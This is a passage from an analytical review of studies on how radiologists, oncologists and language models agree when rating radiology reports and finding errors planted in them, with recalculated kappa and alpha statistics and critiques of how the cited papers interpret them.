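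A written guide can settle some of the style questions in advance. In the guide from *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), a study of chest X-ray reports, it is a difference in reporting style if one report gives precise measurements and the other gives a qualitative description. The cysts would fall under that rule. But the guide classifies a minor incidental finding that only one report mentions as a minor discrepancy, and the difference between a report that lists everything and one that gives only the key abnormalities as style. An omitted biopsy clip could fit either category.

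### Replacing a rater with GPT-4o

Verdone and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could replace a human rater without lowering the panel's agreement. They replaced one rater's answers with the model's and recalculated alpha. They did this for each of the eight raters in turn, then averaged the changes in alpha. A clearly negative average would mean that the model agreed with the other raters less than the people it replaced did.

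The average change was −0.004 for findings, −0.013 for descriptions and 0.002 for diagnoses, none statistically significant. Verdone and colleagues conclude that the model's reliability was comparable to radiologists'.

The test is less sensitive than it looks, because swapping one rater out of eight leaves most of the panel as it was. Eight raters form 28 pairs, and the swap affects only seven of them. For a panel of m raters, the average change is roughly:

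Δ ≈ (2 / m) × (model's agreement with the humans − the humans' agreement with each other)

With eight raters, Δ is a quarter of the actual difference in agreement, so the Δ of −0.013 for descriptions corresponds to a difference of about 0.05, which is still small.

The results for the separate groups are less reassuring. Among the attendings alone, including GPT-4o lowered alpha for descriptions by 0.084. With four raters, Δ is half the difference between the model's agreement with the radiologists and their agreement with each other. By the same approximation, the model's agreement with the attendings was therefore about 0.48, compared with 0.646 among the attendings. Alpha also fell for findings (by 0.026) and diagnoses (by 0.051). Among the residents, it rose slightly on all three questions, by up to 0.042.

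The near-zero result for the whole panel therefore depends on who was on it. GPT-4o agreed with the residents about as well as they agreed with each other, or a little better, but it seems to have agreed with the attendings less than they agreed with each other. If the panel had included only attendings, the paper's conclusion might have been more cautious.

It is unclear how firm that shortfall is. The 95% confidence interval for the attendings' drop on descriptions, −0.157 to −0.018, excludes zero, but the permutation test gave p = 0.499. Verdone and colleagues follow the permutation test and don't explain the conflict. The two methods may test different things. The interval suggests that the drop isn't just due to chance in which reports were chosen, while the permutation test may assess whether the model differs from the attendings more than they differ from each other, which is hard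 to establish with four people. A non-significant difference in 100 reports doesn't show that GPT-4o and a radiologist are interchangeable.

The model also agreed with the attendings' majority answer on 90.5% of pairs for findings, 78.3% for descriptions and 90.4% for diagnoses. These figures exclude the pairs on which the attendings split evenly, where any rater would find it hardest to match a majority.

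### An outlier among the residents

In the Norwegian study *Quality of referrals and adherence to guidelines for adult patients*, Kjelle, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) found a much wider gap between senior and junior raters. The raters judged referrals (doctors' requests for scans) instead of reports. Three consultants and three residents each read the same 283 requests for a head CT after an injury. They classified each scan as justified under the Scandinavian guideline, justified on other grounds, not justified, or impossible to judge without more information.

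Agreement was 0.70 among the consultants and 0.43 among the residents, and the confidence intervals are far apart. These values are Gwet's AC, although Kjelle and colleagues call the statistic kappa, so they are not comparable with the alphas from New York.

Most of the gap comes from one resident, rater D, who asked for more information on 87 referrals (30.7%). The other five raters each did so on 4 to 46 referrals. In a group of three, each person belongs to two of the three pairs, so a single outlier can lower the whole group's agreement. Rater D's agreement with each consultant ranged from 0.36 to 0.43. The other two residents agreed with the consultants at 0.60 to 0.71, about as well as the consultants agreed among themselves.

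Resident D wasn't necessarily wrong. The guideline depends heavily on the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, and only about 35 of the 283 referrals included one. Other essential details were often missing too, and the raters left 156 comments about assumptions they had made to fill the gaps, most often about when the injury happened or what the referring doctor suspected. A rater who asks for the missing facts is arguably following the guideline more closely than colleagues who all make the same guess. Kjelle and colleagues had no independent answer to check against, so their data can't show whether Resident D was right.

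The consultants also differed from one another more than the figure of 0.70 suggests. One wanted more information on 4 referrals and another on 46.

In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, Zanardo, Albano and colleagues (2026) found that senior and junior raters reached the same verdict. The researchers mixed 104 lumbar spine MRI reports by five Italian radiologists with 21 that ChatGPT-4o had written from clinical scenarios, without any images. One board-certified radiologist and two senior residents scored every report from 1 to 5 on six criteria, without knowing who or what had written it. All three gave the human reports significantly higher scores on every criterion except the description of the imaging technique, where they found no difference.

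All three raters preferred the human impressions to the AI ones, but by different margins. The radiologist's median score was 2 for the AI impressions and 4 for the human ones. One resident's medians were 2 and 5, and the other's were 4 and 5. A team that wanted to know whether the AI impressions were acceptable would therefore get a different answer from each resident. Zanardo and colleagues report no agreement statistic, so it is also unclear whether the raters favoured the same individual reports.

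The raters also guessed which reports came from AI. The radiologist was right on 88.0% of the reports, one resident on 65.6% and the other on 94.4%. A rater who called every report human would have been right on 83.2%, so only the second resident did much better. The residents' scores were further apart than either was from the radiologist's.

The weaker guesser, a resident, recognised only 3 of the 21 AI reports but still scored them far below the human ones, so a prejudice against text known to come from AI can't explain the low scores.

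The study provides little evidence about seniority because its only specialist had two years of experience. Zanardo and colleagues acknowledge that senior radiologists might have judged differently.

### Better judgment or shared training

There is a good reason to expect better raters to agree more. *Inter-observer agreement in interpreting intraoperative ultrasonography during brain tumour surgery* gives the usual version: experienced observers converge on the accurate diagnosis, while the errors of inexperienced ones scatter. Suppose that two raters answer a yes-or-no question independently and are each right with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

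P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

At 90% accuracy they agree 82% of the time, and at 70% accuracy only 58%. (The ultrasound study itself found no significant difference by experience.)

The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because real raters are not independent. Two radiologists who learned the same mistaken rule will agree every time it applies. *Differential Diagnosis of Parotid Tumors on Ultrasound* compared six examiners' decision rules, found two pairs of examiners with very similar rules, and suggests that shared training and local conventions may be the cause. Seniority doesn't guarantee agreement either. The attendings who scored discrepancies on the RADPEER scale agreed little more than expected by chance, and in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* the lowest kappa between any two human raters, 0.02, was between two attendings.

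A study needs to compare raters with something besides their own agreement to separate judgment from convention. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, had four radiologists sort neck artery plaques into six types from the text of MRI reports. The two seniors matched an expert consensus on 77.00% of arteries and the two juniors on 61.75%. With help from a language model that had the written criteria in its instructions, the gap shrank from about 15 points to about 4. Much of the seniors' advantage may therefore have come from knowing rules that anyone can look up. Alternatively, both groups may have copied the model, which would have narrowed the gap without teaching the juniors anything.

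In a study of heart MRI reports, *Etiologic classification of suspected MINOCA using cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports*, Károlyi, Wilzeck and colleagues (2026) asked an expert, an intermediate and a junior reader to assign each of 156 cases to one of eight causes. The intermediate and junior readers were both 68.6% accurate, but their intraclass correlations with the reference diagnosis were 0.82 and 0.52, respectively. Károlyi and colleagues infer that the junior reader made larger errors. The equal accuracies are more trustworthy than the difference in agreement, because an intraclass correlation needs numerical scores and the eight diagnoses had no order. If the calculation used their category numbers, confusing diagnosis 1 with diagnosis 8 would count as a huge error only because they are far apart in the list.

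Training can improve both agreement and accuracy. In *Decreased attenuation difference between non-contrast and portal-venous phases of CT*, two residents learned to take one measurement for diagnosing a twisted ovary. Their kappas with the consensus of two senior radiologists rose from 0.29 and 0.24 to 0.75 and 0.72, and their diagnostic accuracy rose from about two-thirds to 81%. In *Improving membranous urethral length measurements on prostate MRI*, online training brought participants closer to each other and to the expert reference, and residents and radiologists benefited about equally. When a question has a correct answer, shared training may therefore improve radiologists' judgment as well as their agreement.

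The largest comparison by seniority, *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), covers reading images rather than rating reports. It collected chest X-ray readings from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, a spread too wide for one department's habits to explain the results. Kappa rose from 0.68 among residents in their second year after medical school to 0.79 among attendings. Yet the attendings' readings matched the original hospital reports least often, at 61.4%, compared with 65% to 68% for residents and 71.2% for fellows. Each original report was a single radiologist's opinion, so the attendings may well have been right where they differed. But a study that used those reports as ground truth would have ranked the attendings last, even though they were the most consistent readers.

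The New York study can't directly separate the two explanations, because it used the attending's final report as the standard and nobody looked at the images again. But if the attendings agreed more because they shared a house style, their advantage over the residents should have been largest for descriptions, where style matters most. It was smallest there, at 0.06, compared with 0.09 for findings and 0.13 for diagnoses. With four raters in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they fit better with the attendings knowing the BI-RADS categories well than with their sharing a preference for certain wording.

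## Twelve radiologists looking for errors planted in emergency reports

Researchers who plant errors in reports know where the errors are without relying on a senior colleague's opinion. Shen, Wu and colleagues did this at a hospital in Guangzhou, China, for *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026). They mainly wanted to test whether DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from 2025, could proofread emergency reports as well as radiologists, but the design also let them score the radiologists.

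The study started with real Chinese reports of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Three radiologists checked that the reports had no errors, and clinical experts then altered half of them. The human readers were tested on 100 reports, 50 without errors and 50 with a total of 64 planted errors. Eighteen of these were mistakes about sides, such as swapping left and right. The experts also planted 12 omissions, 8 wrong words and 14 spelling mistakes of the kind that come from typing Chinese phonetically. The other 12 errors included wrong dates, units and punctuation.

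Four senior radiologists (a grade above attending in Chinese hospitals), four attendings and four residents looked for the errors without seeing the images. They worked in two groups of six, each with two readers of every grade. One group had no examples to work from, while the other had six example reports, one without errors and five with errors pointed out.

| Grade | Errors found without examples (of 64) | Errors found with examples (of 64) | False alarms without examples | False alarms with examples |
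|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors | 47 and 46 (73%, 72%) | 60 and 54 (94%, 84%) | 5 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Attendings | 44 and 42 (69%, 66%) | 45 and 44 (70%, 69%) | 7 and 8 | 4 and 4 |
| Residents | 26 and 23 (41%, 36%) | 34 and 33 (53%, 52%) | 2 and 4 | 4 and 5 |

The weakest senior found more errors than the best attending, and the weakest attending found more than the best resident. This is better evidence that seniority improves judgment than the agreement figures from New York, because the seniors could not score well just by sharing habits. Another attending and another resident checked reports from two other hospitals. Half of these reports had failed quality control. The attending again found more of the errors, 72% compared with the resident's 62%.

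### What the examples and the false alarms show

The group with examples did better in every grade, but the groups had different members, so the examples may not be the reason. Two seniors in the same group differed by six errors, which gives an idea of how much the results of such small groups depend on who is in them.

The two residents without examples found 12 of a possible 36 side errors, and the two with examples found 29. But the two pairs found almost the same number of all other errors, 37 and 38 of a possible 92. One of the example reports placed a bone fragment in the left little finger in the findings and in the right little finger in the impression. This may have reminded the residents who saw it to check sides, or that pair may always have been more careful about them.

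Only the language models were tested both with and without examples, and the benefit of examples varied a lot between them. DeepSeek-R1 found 39 errors without examples and 54 with them, while xAI's Grok 3 found 34 without and 36 with them.

False alarms differed much less by seniority. The four seniors raised 14 in total, the attendings 23 and the residents 15. The residents' weakness was overlooking errors rather than raising false alarms. A resident's flag was about as trustworthy as an attending's, but the absence of a flag from a resident was much weaker evidence that a report was correct. Some of the false alarms may have been real errors, since Shen and colleagues counted only the planted ones and their three checkers could have missed others.

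The paper's text and tables conflict in places. According to the abstract, one of the residents with examples found 25% of the omissions, but the results table gives 5 of 12, or 42%. The table is probably right, because its figures for the five error types add up to that resident's total of 33.

An earlier study from Cologne used the same design but found a much smaller effect of seniority. The researchers planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 reports and gave the reports to six radiologists and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, according to the Radiological Society of North America's news article *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*. Gertz and colleagues (2024), in *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, report that the two seniors found 89.3% of the errors on average, the two attendings 80.0% and the two residents 80.0%. GPT-4 found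 82.7%.

The better of the two Cologne seniors found 142 errors (94.7%). Since the pair averaged 134, the other must have found about 126, or 84%. The gap between the two seniors was larger than the gap between the average senior and the average resident. It is unclear why residents did so much worse in Guangzhou. The reports, language and planted errors all differed, and two or four residents are too few to represent a country's training.

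### Overlooking an error or not counting it as one

A radiologist who doesn't flag a planted error has either overlooked it or seen it and decided it isn't an error. Both lower the detection rate and create disagreement with colleagues who flag it.

When radiologists miss a side error, they have nearly always overlooked it, because no radiologist would defend a report whose two parts name different sides. The twelve readers missed more than a quarter of these errors. They also found about 71% of the errors in X-ray reports but only 59% of those in CT and MRI reports, which tend to be longer. Errors are easier to overlook in a longer report, but there's no obvious reason for length to change what a reader counts as an error. Fatigue may also have contributed, as the radiologists spent between three and five and a half hours on the 100 reports.

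Omissions are less clear-cut. Shen and colleagues illustrate them with a real head scan report whose findings mention thickened sinus lining and some fluid, while the impression reads "Normal study". That is an error under their definition. But without overlooking anything, a radiologist whose task was to rule out bleeding might choose to leave the sinuses out of the impression, and another might object only to the word "normal".

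Researchers can score overlooked errors because they and the reader agree on the right answer once someone points to the sentence. For the same reason, a resident who misses wrong-side errors can practise on reports with known errors, see which ones they missed and retake the test.

An answer key is only a list of what its makers consider wrong, so a reader with a different standard loses points without making a mistake. Training can teach that reader to follow the key, which raises agreement but doesn't make the key's standard right.

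Answer keys differ between studies. In *From zero-shot to fine-tuning*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Chinese ultrasound reports for six radiologists and a set of language models to find. They counted a missing lesion size, shape or margin as an omission, and also treated unnecessary repetition and irrelevant detail as errors. In the Guangzhou study, omissions were mainly mismatches between findings and impression, and wordiness had no separate category. Leaving out the shape of a benign cyst could therefore be an error in Lai and colleagues' study but not in the Guangzhou one. The breast imaging attendings in New York would have considered much of what Lai and colleagues scored as error to be a matter of style.

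Radiologists use separate words for mistakes and reasonable disagreements. Brady writes that "error" implies there is no room for disagreement about what is correct, and prefers "discrepancy" for the many cases in which conscientious radiologists reasonably differ. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (2026) likewise reserves "error" for an interpretation that is wrong by an appropriate reference standard. Planting errors in reports, a method researchers also use to build benchmarks from CT reports, creates such a standard only for the planted changes.

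In the last stage of the Guangzhou study, DeepSeek-R1 checked 800 real emergency reports with no planted errors and flagged 207. Two senior radiologists judged that 117 of these (56.5%) contained true errors, but they thought that 17 of the 90 false alarms could still improve the report. In seven of the 17, the model had suggested adding a relevant detail from the findings to the impression, such as a compressed nerve root or a narrowed spinal canal, which is very close to the study's own definition of an omission. Another of the 17 corrected typing or grammar, although spelling was one of the study's five error types.

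If those seven suggestions counted as true errors, 59.9% of the flags would be correct, and if all 17 counted, 64.7% would be, with no change to the model or the reports. Shen and colleagues also estimate from the 117 reports that 14.6% of emergency reports contain an error. This is a minimum, since it includes only errors that the model flagged.

### Whether low kappa shows subjectivity

Shen and colleagues also measured agreement between each pair of readers by calculating Cohen's kappa on the types of error they had assigned. Between human readers, kappa ranged from 0.02, for the two attendings without examples, to 0.66. The text attributes the highest value to attending 2 and resident 1 with examples, but the results table lists both in the group without examples. Shen and colleagues may have restarted the numbering of readers in each group for the agreement analysis.

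They conclude from these values that detecting errors is inherently subjective and that even experienced clinicians may apply different criteria. This may be true, but low kappa is weak evidence for it, because two readers who apply the same criteria will also disagree if they miss different errors. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* makes the general point that kappa depends on how often each rater classifies items correctly.

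A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that half the reports contain one error and that two readers have exactly the same idea of what an error is. Each finds a share s of the errors, overlooks the rest at random and never raises a false alarm. If kappa measures whether they flagged the same reports, its expected value is:

κ = s / (2 − s)

The two attendings without examples found 67.2% of the errors on average, which gives a kappa of 0.51. The residents in their group found 38.3%, which gives 0.24. On the usual verbal scale, agreement would be only "moderate" for the attendings and "fair" for the residents, although in the model they can disagree only because they noticed different errors.

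False alarms lower kappa further. If the two attendings' 7 and 8 false alarms fell at random on clean reports, their expected kappa would drop from 0.51 to about 0.28. That drop would be about half as large as the one from overlooking a third of the errors.

The observed 0.02 is still lower than that. Chance may explain part of the gap, because this was the lowest of 30 pairs of human readers and a kappa from 100 reports is imprecise. The use of error types may explain more of it. A reader who finds "right" where the report should say "left" could classify the error as side confusion or as wrong words, since the study counts substitutions as wrong words. If two readers classify it differently, their measured agreement falls even though both caught the error.

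The two attendings found similar numbers of each type of error: 9 and 8 omissions, 5 and 4 wrong words, 8 and 10 spelling errors, 11 and 14 wrong sides, and 8 and 6 errors in the mixed category. (The first attending's counts add up to 41 instead of 44, so one of those counts may be slightly too low.) If the attendings had different standards, one of them should have ignored some type of error that the other flagged, and there is little sign of this. They could still have had different standards within a type, but it seems more likely that they proofread about equally well and missed different errors.

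It would have helped to ask each reader to go back over the planted errors they left unflagged and say whether they considered them errors. The answers would have separated errors the reader overlooked from those the reader left unflagged because of a different standard. Shen and colleagues describe no such step.

They also contrast the variable human readers with what they call more consistent agreement between AI and humans, and suggest that AI could standardise the assessment. The numbers don't support this well. Without examples, DeepSeek-R1's kappa with the radiologists ranged from 0.42 to 0.57. With examples, the model found far more of the errors, but its kappa ranged from 0.09 to 0.45. The radiologists differed between the two conditions, so the values aren't directly comparable, but the model could clearly be right without agreeing with the radiologists.

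### Agreement on real errors

Two other Chinese studies separate finding an error from classifying it, using errors that nobody planted. In *RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists with 15 and 12 years of experience marked mistakes such as misspellings, wrong sides and wrong units in 1,000 finalised reports. Their kappa for detecting errors was 0.77. For the errors that both had found, their agreement on the type was 0.94. The gap is partly due to the choice of statistic, because the second figure is Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa and most of the errors were spelling mistakes. Still, the two radiologists seldom disagreed about the type of error.

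In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two senior radiologists checked 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, again without images. Before they discussed their disagreements, their kappa for whether a report contained an error was 0.783. For the type of error in confirmed cases, it was between 0.816 and 0.975.

Wang and colleagues also had three less experienced radiologists look for the errors in 300 of the faulty reports, after training on the definitions and a short practice session. The radiologist with ten years of experience found and correctly classified 67% of the errors, the one with six years 53%, and the one with three years 45%. Readers evidently still miss errors when they have written definitions, though these percentages also count an error as missed if the reader found it but misclassified it.

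The two seniors' disagreements suggest the opposite. Their published agreement rates imply that both flagged the same 3,800 or so reports and that only one flagged about 1,980 others. After discussion, they confirmed errors in 4,431 reports. If those included every report both had flagged, they included only about 630 of the reports that one had flagged alone. In roughly two-thirds of their disagreements, then, one radiologist had flagged an error that both later agreed was not there.

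This is the reverse of the Guangzhou results, where the twelve readers missed 270 errors and raised 52 false alarms. Much of the difference comes from the proportion of reports that contained errors. By the same estimate, each Kunming senior missed about 7% of the confirmed errors and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the clean reports, but there were more than 20 clean reports for every faulty one. A test set in which half the reports contain errors therefore overstates the share of radiologists' disagreements in routine work that comes from missed errors.

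The Kunming figures can't show why the seniors dropped those 1,350 or so flags. Some were probably misreadings, which a second look would correct. In other cases, one radiologist may have applied a stricter standard, then deferred to a colleague. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (2024) notes that, when a diagnosis is unclear, such disagreements may be better described as differences of opinion than as errors. A consensus label records only the two radiologists' final decision, so it doesn't distinguish misreadings from differences of opinion.

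## Radiologists and oncologists rating CT impressions

Many complaints about an impression are less definite than a planted error. The impression may be too long, for example, or put a harmless cyst ahead of a growing tumour. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues asked ten clinicians to judge impressions of CT scans from Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida (*Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, 2026). The radiologists agreed fairly well about which impressions were concise but hardly at all about which were correct.

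The study used 200 reports on cancer patients, 50 from each of four attending abdominal radiologists, and compared three impressions for each report. The radiologist wrote the first. A commercial model wrote the second, after its developer, Rad AI, tuned it on two to five years of past reports from each of the four radiologists. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the third from detailed instructions but without example reports. Both models worked from the findings, the reason for the exam and the scan protocol, not from the images.

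Each of the four original authors rated the impressions for their own 50 cases, at least six months after the newest scan. Three independent abdominal radiologists and three oncologists rated 80 cases each, so 40 of the 200 cases had two raters within each of these two groups. All the agreement figures come from those 40 cases. The original authors have no agreement figures because no two of them rated the same case.

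The raters did not know where each impression came from. Phadke and colleagues gave them no training or practice round because they wanted real-world opinions rather than ones shaped by instructions. Any differences in how the radiologists understood "complete" therefore went uncorrected.

Rad AI makes the tuned model and funded the study. Phadke and colleagues state that the company had no role in the clinical scoring, interpretation or writing. But several authors are or were Rad AI employees, including the one who drafted the paper and most of those who did the statistical analysis. Andrew Del Gaizo, the corresponding author, is a radiologist at Moffitt and a chief medical information officer at Rad AI, according to TechTarget's *Why radiologists prefer domain-specific AI over generic AI*.

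### Agreement on length but not on correctness

The radiologists scored completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 3, and the oncologists scored clarity and clinical utility. Both groups also scored the likelihood and extent of harm to the patient and chose the impression they preferred. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha with 95% confidence intervals.

| Raters | Criterion | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
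| Independent radiologists | Conciseness | 0.67 (0.54 to 0.76) |
| Independent radiologists | Completeness | 0.30 (0.09 to 0.50) |
| Independent radiologists | Extent of harm | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.20) |
| Independent radiologists | Likelihood of harm | 0.05 (−0.09 to 0.18) |
| Independent radiologists | Correctness | 0.03 (−0.10 to 0.16) |
| Independent radiologists | Preferred impression | 0.03 (−0.17 to 0.23) |
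| Oncologists | Preferred impression | 0.29 (0.05 to 0.50) |
| Oncologists | Extent of harm | 0.12 (−0.04 to 0.29) |
| Oncologists | Likelihood of harm | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.20) |
| Oncologists | Clarity | 0.05 (−0.12 to 0.23) |
| Oncologists | Clinical utility | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.01) |

Conciseness was easy to agree on because the impressions differed so much in length. GPT-4.1's averaged 75 words and listed about six separate items. The radiologists' averaged 41 words and the tuned model's 34, and both listed about three items. The independent radiologists gave GPT-4.1 an average of 1.36 for conciseness and the other two 2.72 and 2.80, a distinction that a word count could have largely reproduced.

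The published averages and standard deviations show how much of the alpha this one difference could produce. Suppose that the raters agreed only about the three types of impression, and that their scores within each type were unrelated. Alpha for numerical scores would then be roughly the share of the variance that lies between the types:

α ≈ variance between types / (variance between types + variance within types) = 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.24) ≈ 0.65

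That is almost all of the reported alpha of 0.67. The radiologists may therefore have agreed that GPT-4.1 was wordy but agreed little on other questions of conciseness, such as which of two human impressions was more concise. The estimate is rough because it uses the group's scores for all 200 cases, while alpha was calculated from only 40. Still, it is a reason not to treat 0.67 as evidence of a general ability to judge conciseness.

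The same calculation for completeness gives 0.06, well below the reported alpha of 0.30. So the radiologists agreed somewhat about which particular impressions left things out, beyond any shared view of the three types, but their agreement was still poor.

Correctness had no such contrast between the three types to raise its alpha. They averaged 2.80, 2.85 and 2.88 out of 3, which implies that about 86% of the individual scores were a 3. Two radiologists who gave 3s at that rate without reading anything would agree about 76% of the time, and an alpha of 0.03 corresponds to about 77% agreement. Because of the prevalence effect, alpha again depends on a handful of impressions. Each rater would have marked down about 16 of the 120 impressions in the 40 shared cases for correctness, and by this estimate only two or three of those were the same for both raters. If eight had been the same, alpha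 would have been about 0.4.

The radiologists mostly gave top marks for correctness, so the near-zero alpha doesn't show that they held opposite views of what is correct. It does show that one radiologist marking an impression down for correctness was a poor predictor of whether a colleague would too. On the same rough figures, a second radiologist would also mark it down about 16% of the time, barely above the rate for impressions in general.

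A different statistic could have hidden the low agreement at Moffitt. In *Do oncologists prefer subspecialty radiology reports?* (Rizzo, Del Grande and colleagues, 2021), a senior and a junior oncologist in Switzerland rated 200 CT reports from 1 to 5. Average scores were also near the top of the scale, between 4.09 and 4.68, but agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.84 on Gwet's coefficient, which Rizzo and colleagues chose to avoid the prevalence effect. Using the shares estimated above, Gwet's coefficient for the Moffitt correctness scores would be about 0.7 instead of 0.03, so the Swiss oncologists may have been no more consistent than the Moffitt radiologists.

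Rizzo and colleagues also stress that the oncologists agreed more on reports by cancer imaging specialists than on reports by general radiologists. The specialists' reports also scored higher, and Gwet's coefficient tends to rise as scores bunch together, so some of the difference in agreement may be an artefact.

The prevalence effect explains less of the low alpha for the Moffitt oncologists' clinical utility scores. These scores averaged about 2.7, and by the same method only around 70% of them were a 3. This greater variation should have made agreement easier to detect, but alpha was still slightly negative.

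### A shared preference without agreement on cases

Phadke and colleagues report preferences as differences between shares. Those differences imply the following shares for each group.

| Raters | Radiologist's own impression | Tuned model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Independent radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

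The independent radiologists preferred each of the other two impressions to GPT-4.1's by about 30 percentage points. But alpha for their preferences was 0.03, so two radiologists picked the same impression in about 16 of the 40 shared cases, which is what we would expect by chance given how often they chose each impression overall.

These results are compatible. If no radiologist ever picked GPT-4.1 and each tossed a coin between the other two, GPT-4.1 would lose every comparison, so the group preference could not be stronger. But any two radiologists would agree only half the time, as often as chance predicts, and alpha would be 0. Alpha measures whether knowing the case helps to predict the choice once the overall shares are known. The Moffitt radiologists' choices were close to a coin toss because most of those choices were between two impressions that the group liked equally.

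Even if individual choices are noisy, many cases together can establish whether radiologists as a group prefer the tuned model or GPT-4.1. But one radiologist's choice is nearly worthless here for labeling the best of three impressions for a given patient.

Even the group preference comes from only three independent radiologists. They chose GPT-4.1 about 33 times in 240, and the published figures don't show how many of those choices each radiologist made. The total would be the same if one radiologist chose GPT-4.1 in 33 of 80 cases and the other two never did. The very small p-values come from treating every choice as a separate piece of evidence. Phadke and colleagues acknowledge that low p-values may reflect the personal preferences of a few raters.

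The oncologists had the opposite combination. As a group they had no significant preference, but their alpha was 0.29, which corresponds to the same choice in about 21 of 40 cases where chance would give 13. They seem to have liked different impressions for different patients, and to have agreed somewhat about which. The group's shares alone would have suggested that they didn't care. (The intervals for 0.29 and 0.03 overlap, so it isn't certain that the oncologists agreed more than the radiologists did.)

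### Authors and their own style

The original authors preferred their own impressions to the tuned model's by 9 points, with a reported p-value of 0.07. That p-value overstates the evidence because Phadke and colleagues used a test meant for two separate samples, but here choosing one impression meant rejecting the other. The original authors chose their own text about 105 times and the tuned model's about 87 times, and comparing those counts directly gives a p-value of about 0.19.

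The scores are slightly better evidence. The radiologists who wrote the original impressions rated them as more complete than the tuned model's (2.87 against 2.74), while the independent radiologists saw a smaller gap (2.73 against 2.66) that was not significant. The writers may have preferred their own impressions for reasons other than vanity. A radiologist who looked at the scan and decided that a small lymph node was worth mentioning may see its absence as an omission, even if a colleague thinks it was sensible to leave it out for brevity.

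The authors chose the human text 10 points more often than the independent radiologists did, and chose GPT-4.1's text 10 points less often. The two groups chose the tuned model's text at almost the same rate. A preference among the authors for text that sounded like their own would produce this pattern, because the tuned model had learned from their reports. Phadke and colleagues think the model probably picked up both personal style and general knowledge of radiology. Their design can't separate the two, because GPT-4.1 had neither the tuning nor any example to copy.

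An older study of PET scans, which show how active tissue is, found that physicians preferred their own work by a much larger margin. Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, had three physicians rate impressions for 12 of their own cases and 12 of their colleagues'. The physicians gave their own impressions 4.75 out of 5 for overall utility and their colleagues' 4.03. Impressions from a model that imitated the rater's style scored 4.08 on the rater's own cases, about the same as colleagues' impressions.

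But the model's impressions and colleagues' impressions lost points for different reasons. Compared with their own impressions, the physicians marked colleagues' down most for clarity and organisation (2.50 out of 3 against 2.92) and the model's down most for factual correctness (2.58 against 2.97). An overall score of about 4 could therefore mean an accurate impression in someone else's style or a familiar-sounding one with mistakes. Tie et al. interpret the gap between physicians' scores for their own and colleagues' impressions as a strong preference for their own style, and the low marks for clarity and organisation support that.

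Hiding the source doesn't fully remove such preferences, because a radiologist who writes three short items will know that a list of six isn't their own work. Participants in *Using Large Language Models To Translate Machine Results To Human Results* (2025) said the most common sign of a GPT-4 report was too much detail, especially about normal anatomy. The paper argues that blinding removed confirmation bias, but this is hard to accept if the text itself revealed the source.

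In *Evaluation of GPT-4's Chest X-Ray Impression Generation*, raters gave an average of 18.1 points to impressions they believed were written by a human and 13.4 to those they believed were written by AI. They may have marked text down because they thought a machine had written it, or they may have guessed "AI" because the text was bad. The second explanation fits a resident in the study by Zanardo and colleagues, who seldom recognised AI reports but still gave them low scores.

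### Radiologists and referring doctors

The oncologists, the only raters at Moffitt who use impressions to treat patients, chose GPT-4.1's impressions about as often as the human ones. They rated GPT-4.1's slightly clearer, averaging 2.92 against 2.79 for the radiologists' and 2.76 for the tuned model's, and gave them a lower score for the extent of possible harm, 1.05 against 1.17 and 1.18. They rated all three about equally useful, at 2.68 or 2.69. GPT-4.1's extra words may have explained things that a radiologist takes for granted without changing what an oncologist would do next.

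The independent radiologists saw no such advantage in safety. Their average rating for the extent of harm was 1.14 for GPT-4.1 and 1.12 for the human impressions. The tuned model had the highest average, 1.21, and differed from the human impressions with a p-value of 0.03. This result appears in the paper's table but contradicts its text, which says that neither group of radiologists saw a significant difference in harm between human and AI impressions. With so many comparisons and an alpha of 0.07, the result could easily be due to chance.

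Three years earlier, *Evaluating GPT-4 on Impressions Generation in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Ong and colleagues, 2023) had reported sharper disagreement between radiologists and referring physicians. Three radiologists and two referring physicians rated human and GPT-4 impressions for 50 chest X-rays. The radiologists rated the human impressions as more coherent, comprehensive and factually consistent, and less harmful. The referring physicians rated GPT-4's as more coherent and less harmful.

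Length is unlikely to explain that split, because Sun and colleagues had asked GPT-4 for a single short line. The split was also not only a matter of taste, because the raters disagreed about omissions, which can be checked against the findings. One of the radiologists' main complaints about GPT-4 was that it missed important information, whereas some of the referring physicians favoured it because they thought it missed less. But the study had five raters and did not report agreement within either group, so the split may be between individuals as much as between professions.

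Referring doctors may still mind long impressions. In *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two thoracic surgeons and a radiologist rated impressions by nine models. They found the impressions generally complete and correct, but neither concise nor like a radiologist's writing. Adding example reports to the instructions improved both, which suggests that GPT-4.1 might have done better at Moffitt with a few examples. In *Radiology reporting preferences* (2025), a survey of referring clinicians, a majority wanted structured reports with some narrative, and highly templated reports got the lowest ratings for appearance and detail.

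A study that asks only radiologists will therefore measure what radiologists value. Oncologists are better judges of clarity, but relying on radiologists is reasonable for correctness, since an oncologist who reads a clear, confident impression may not notice that the findings don't support it.

### Legitimate difference or error

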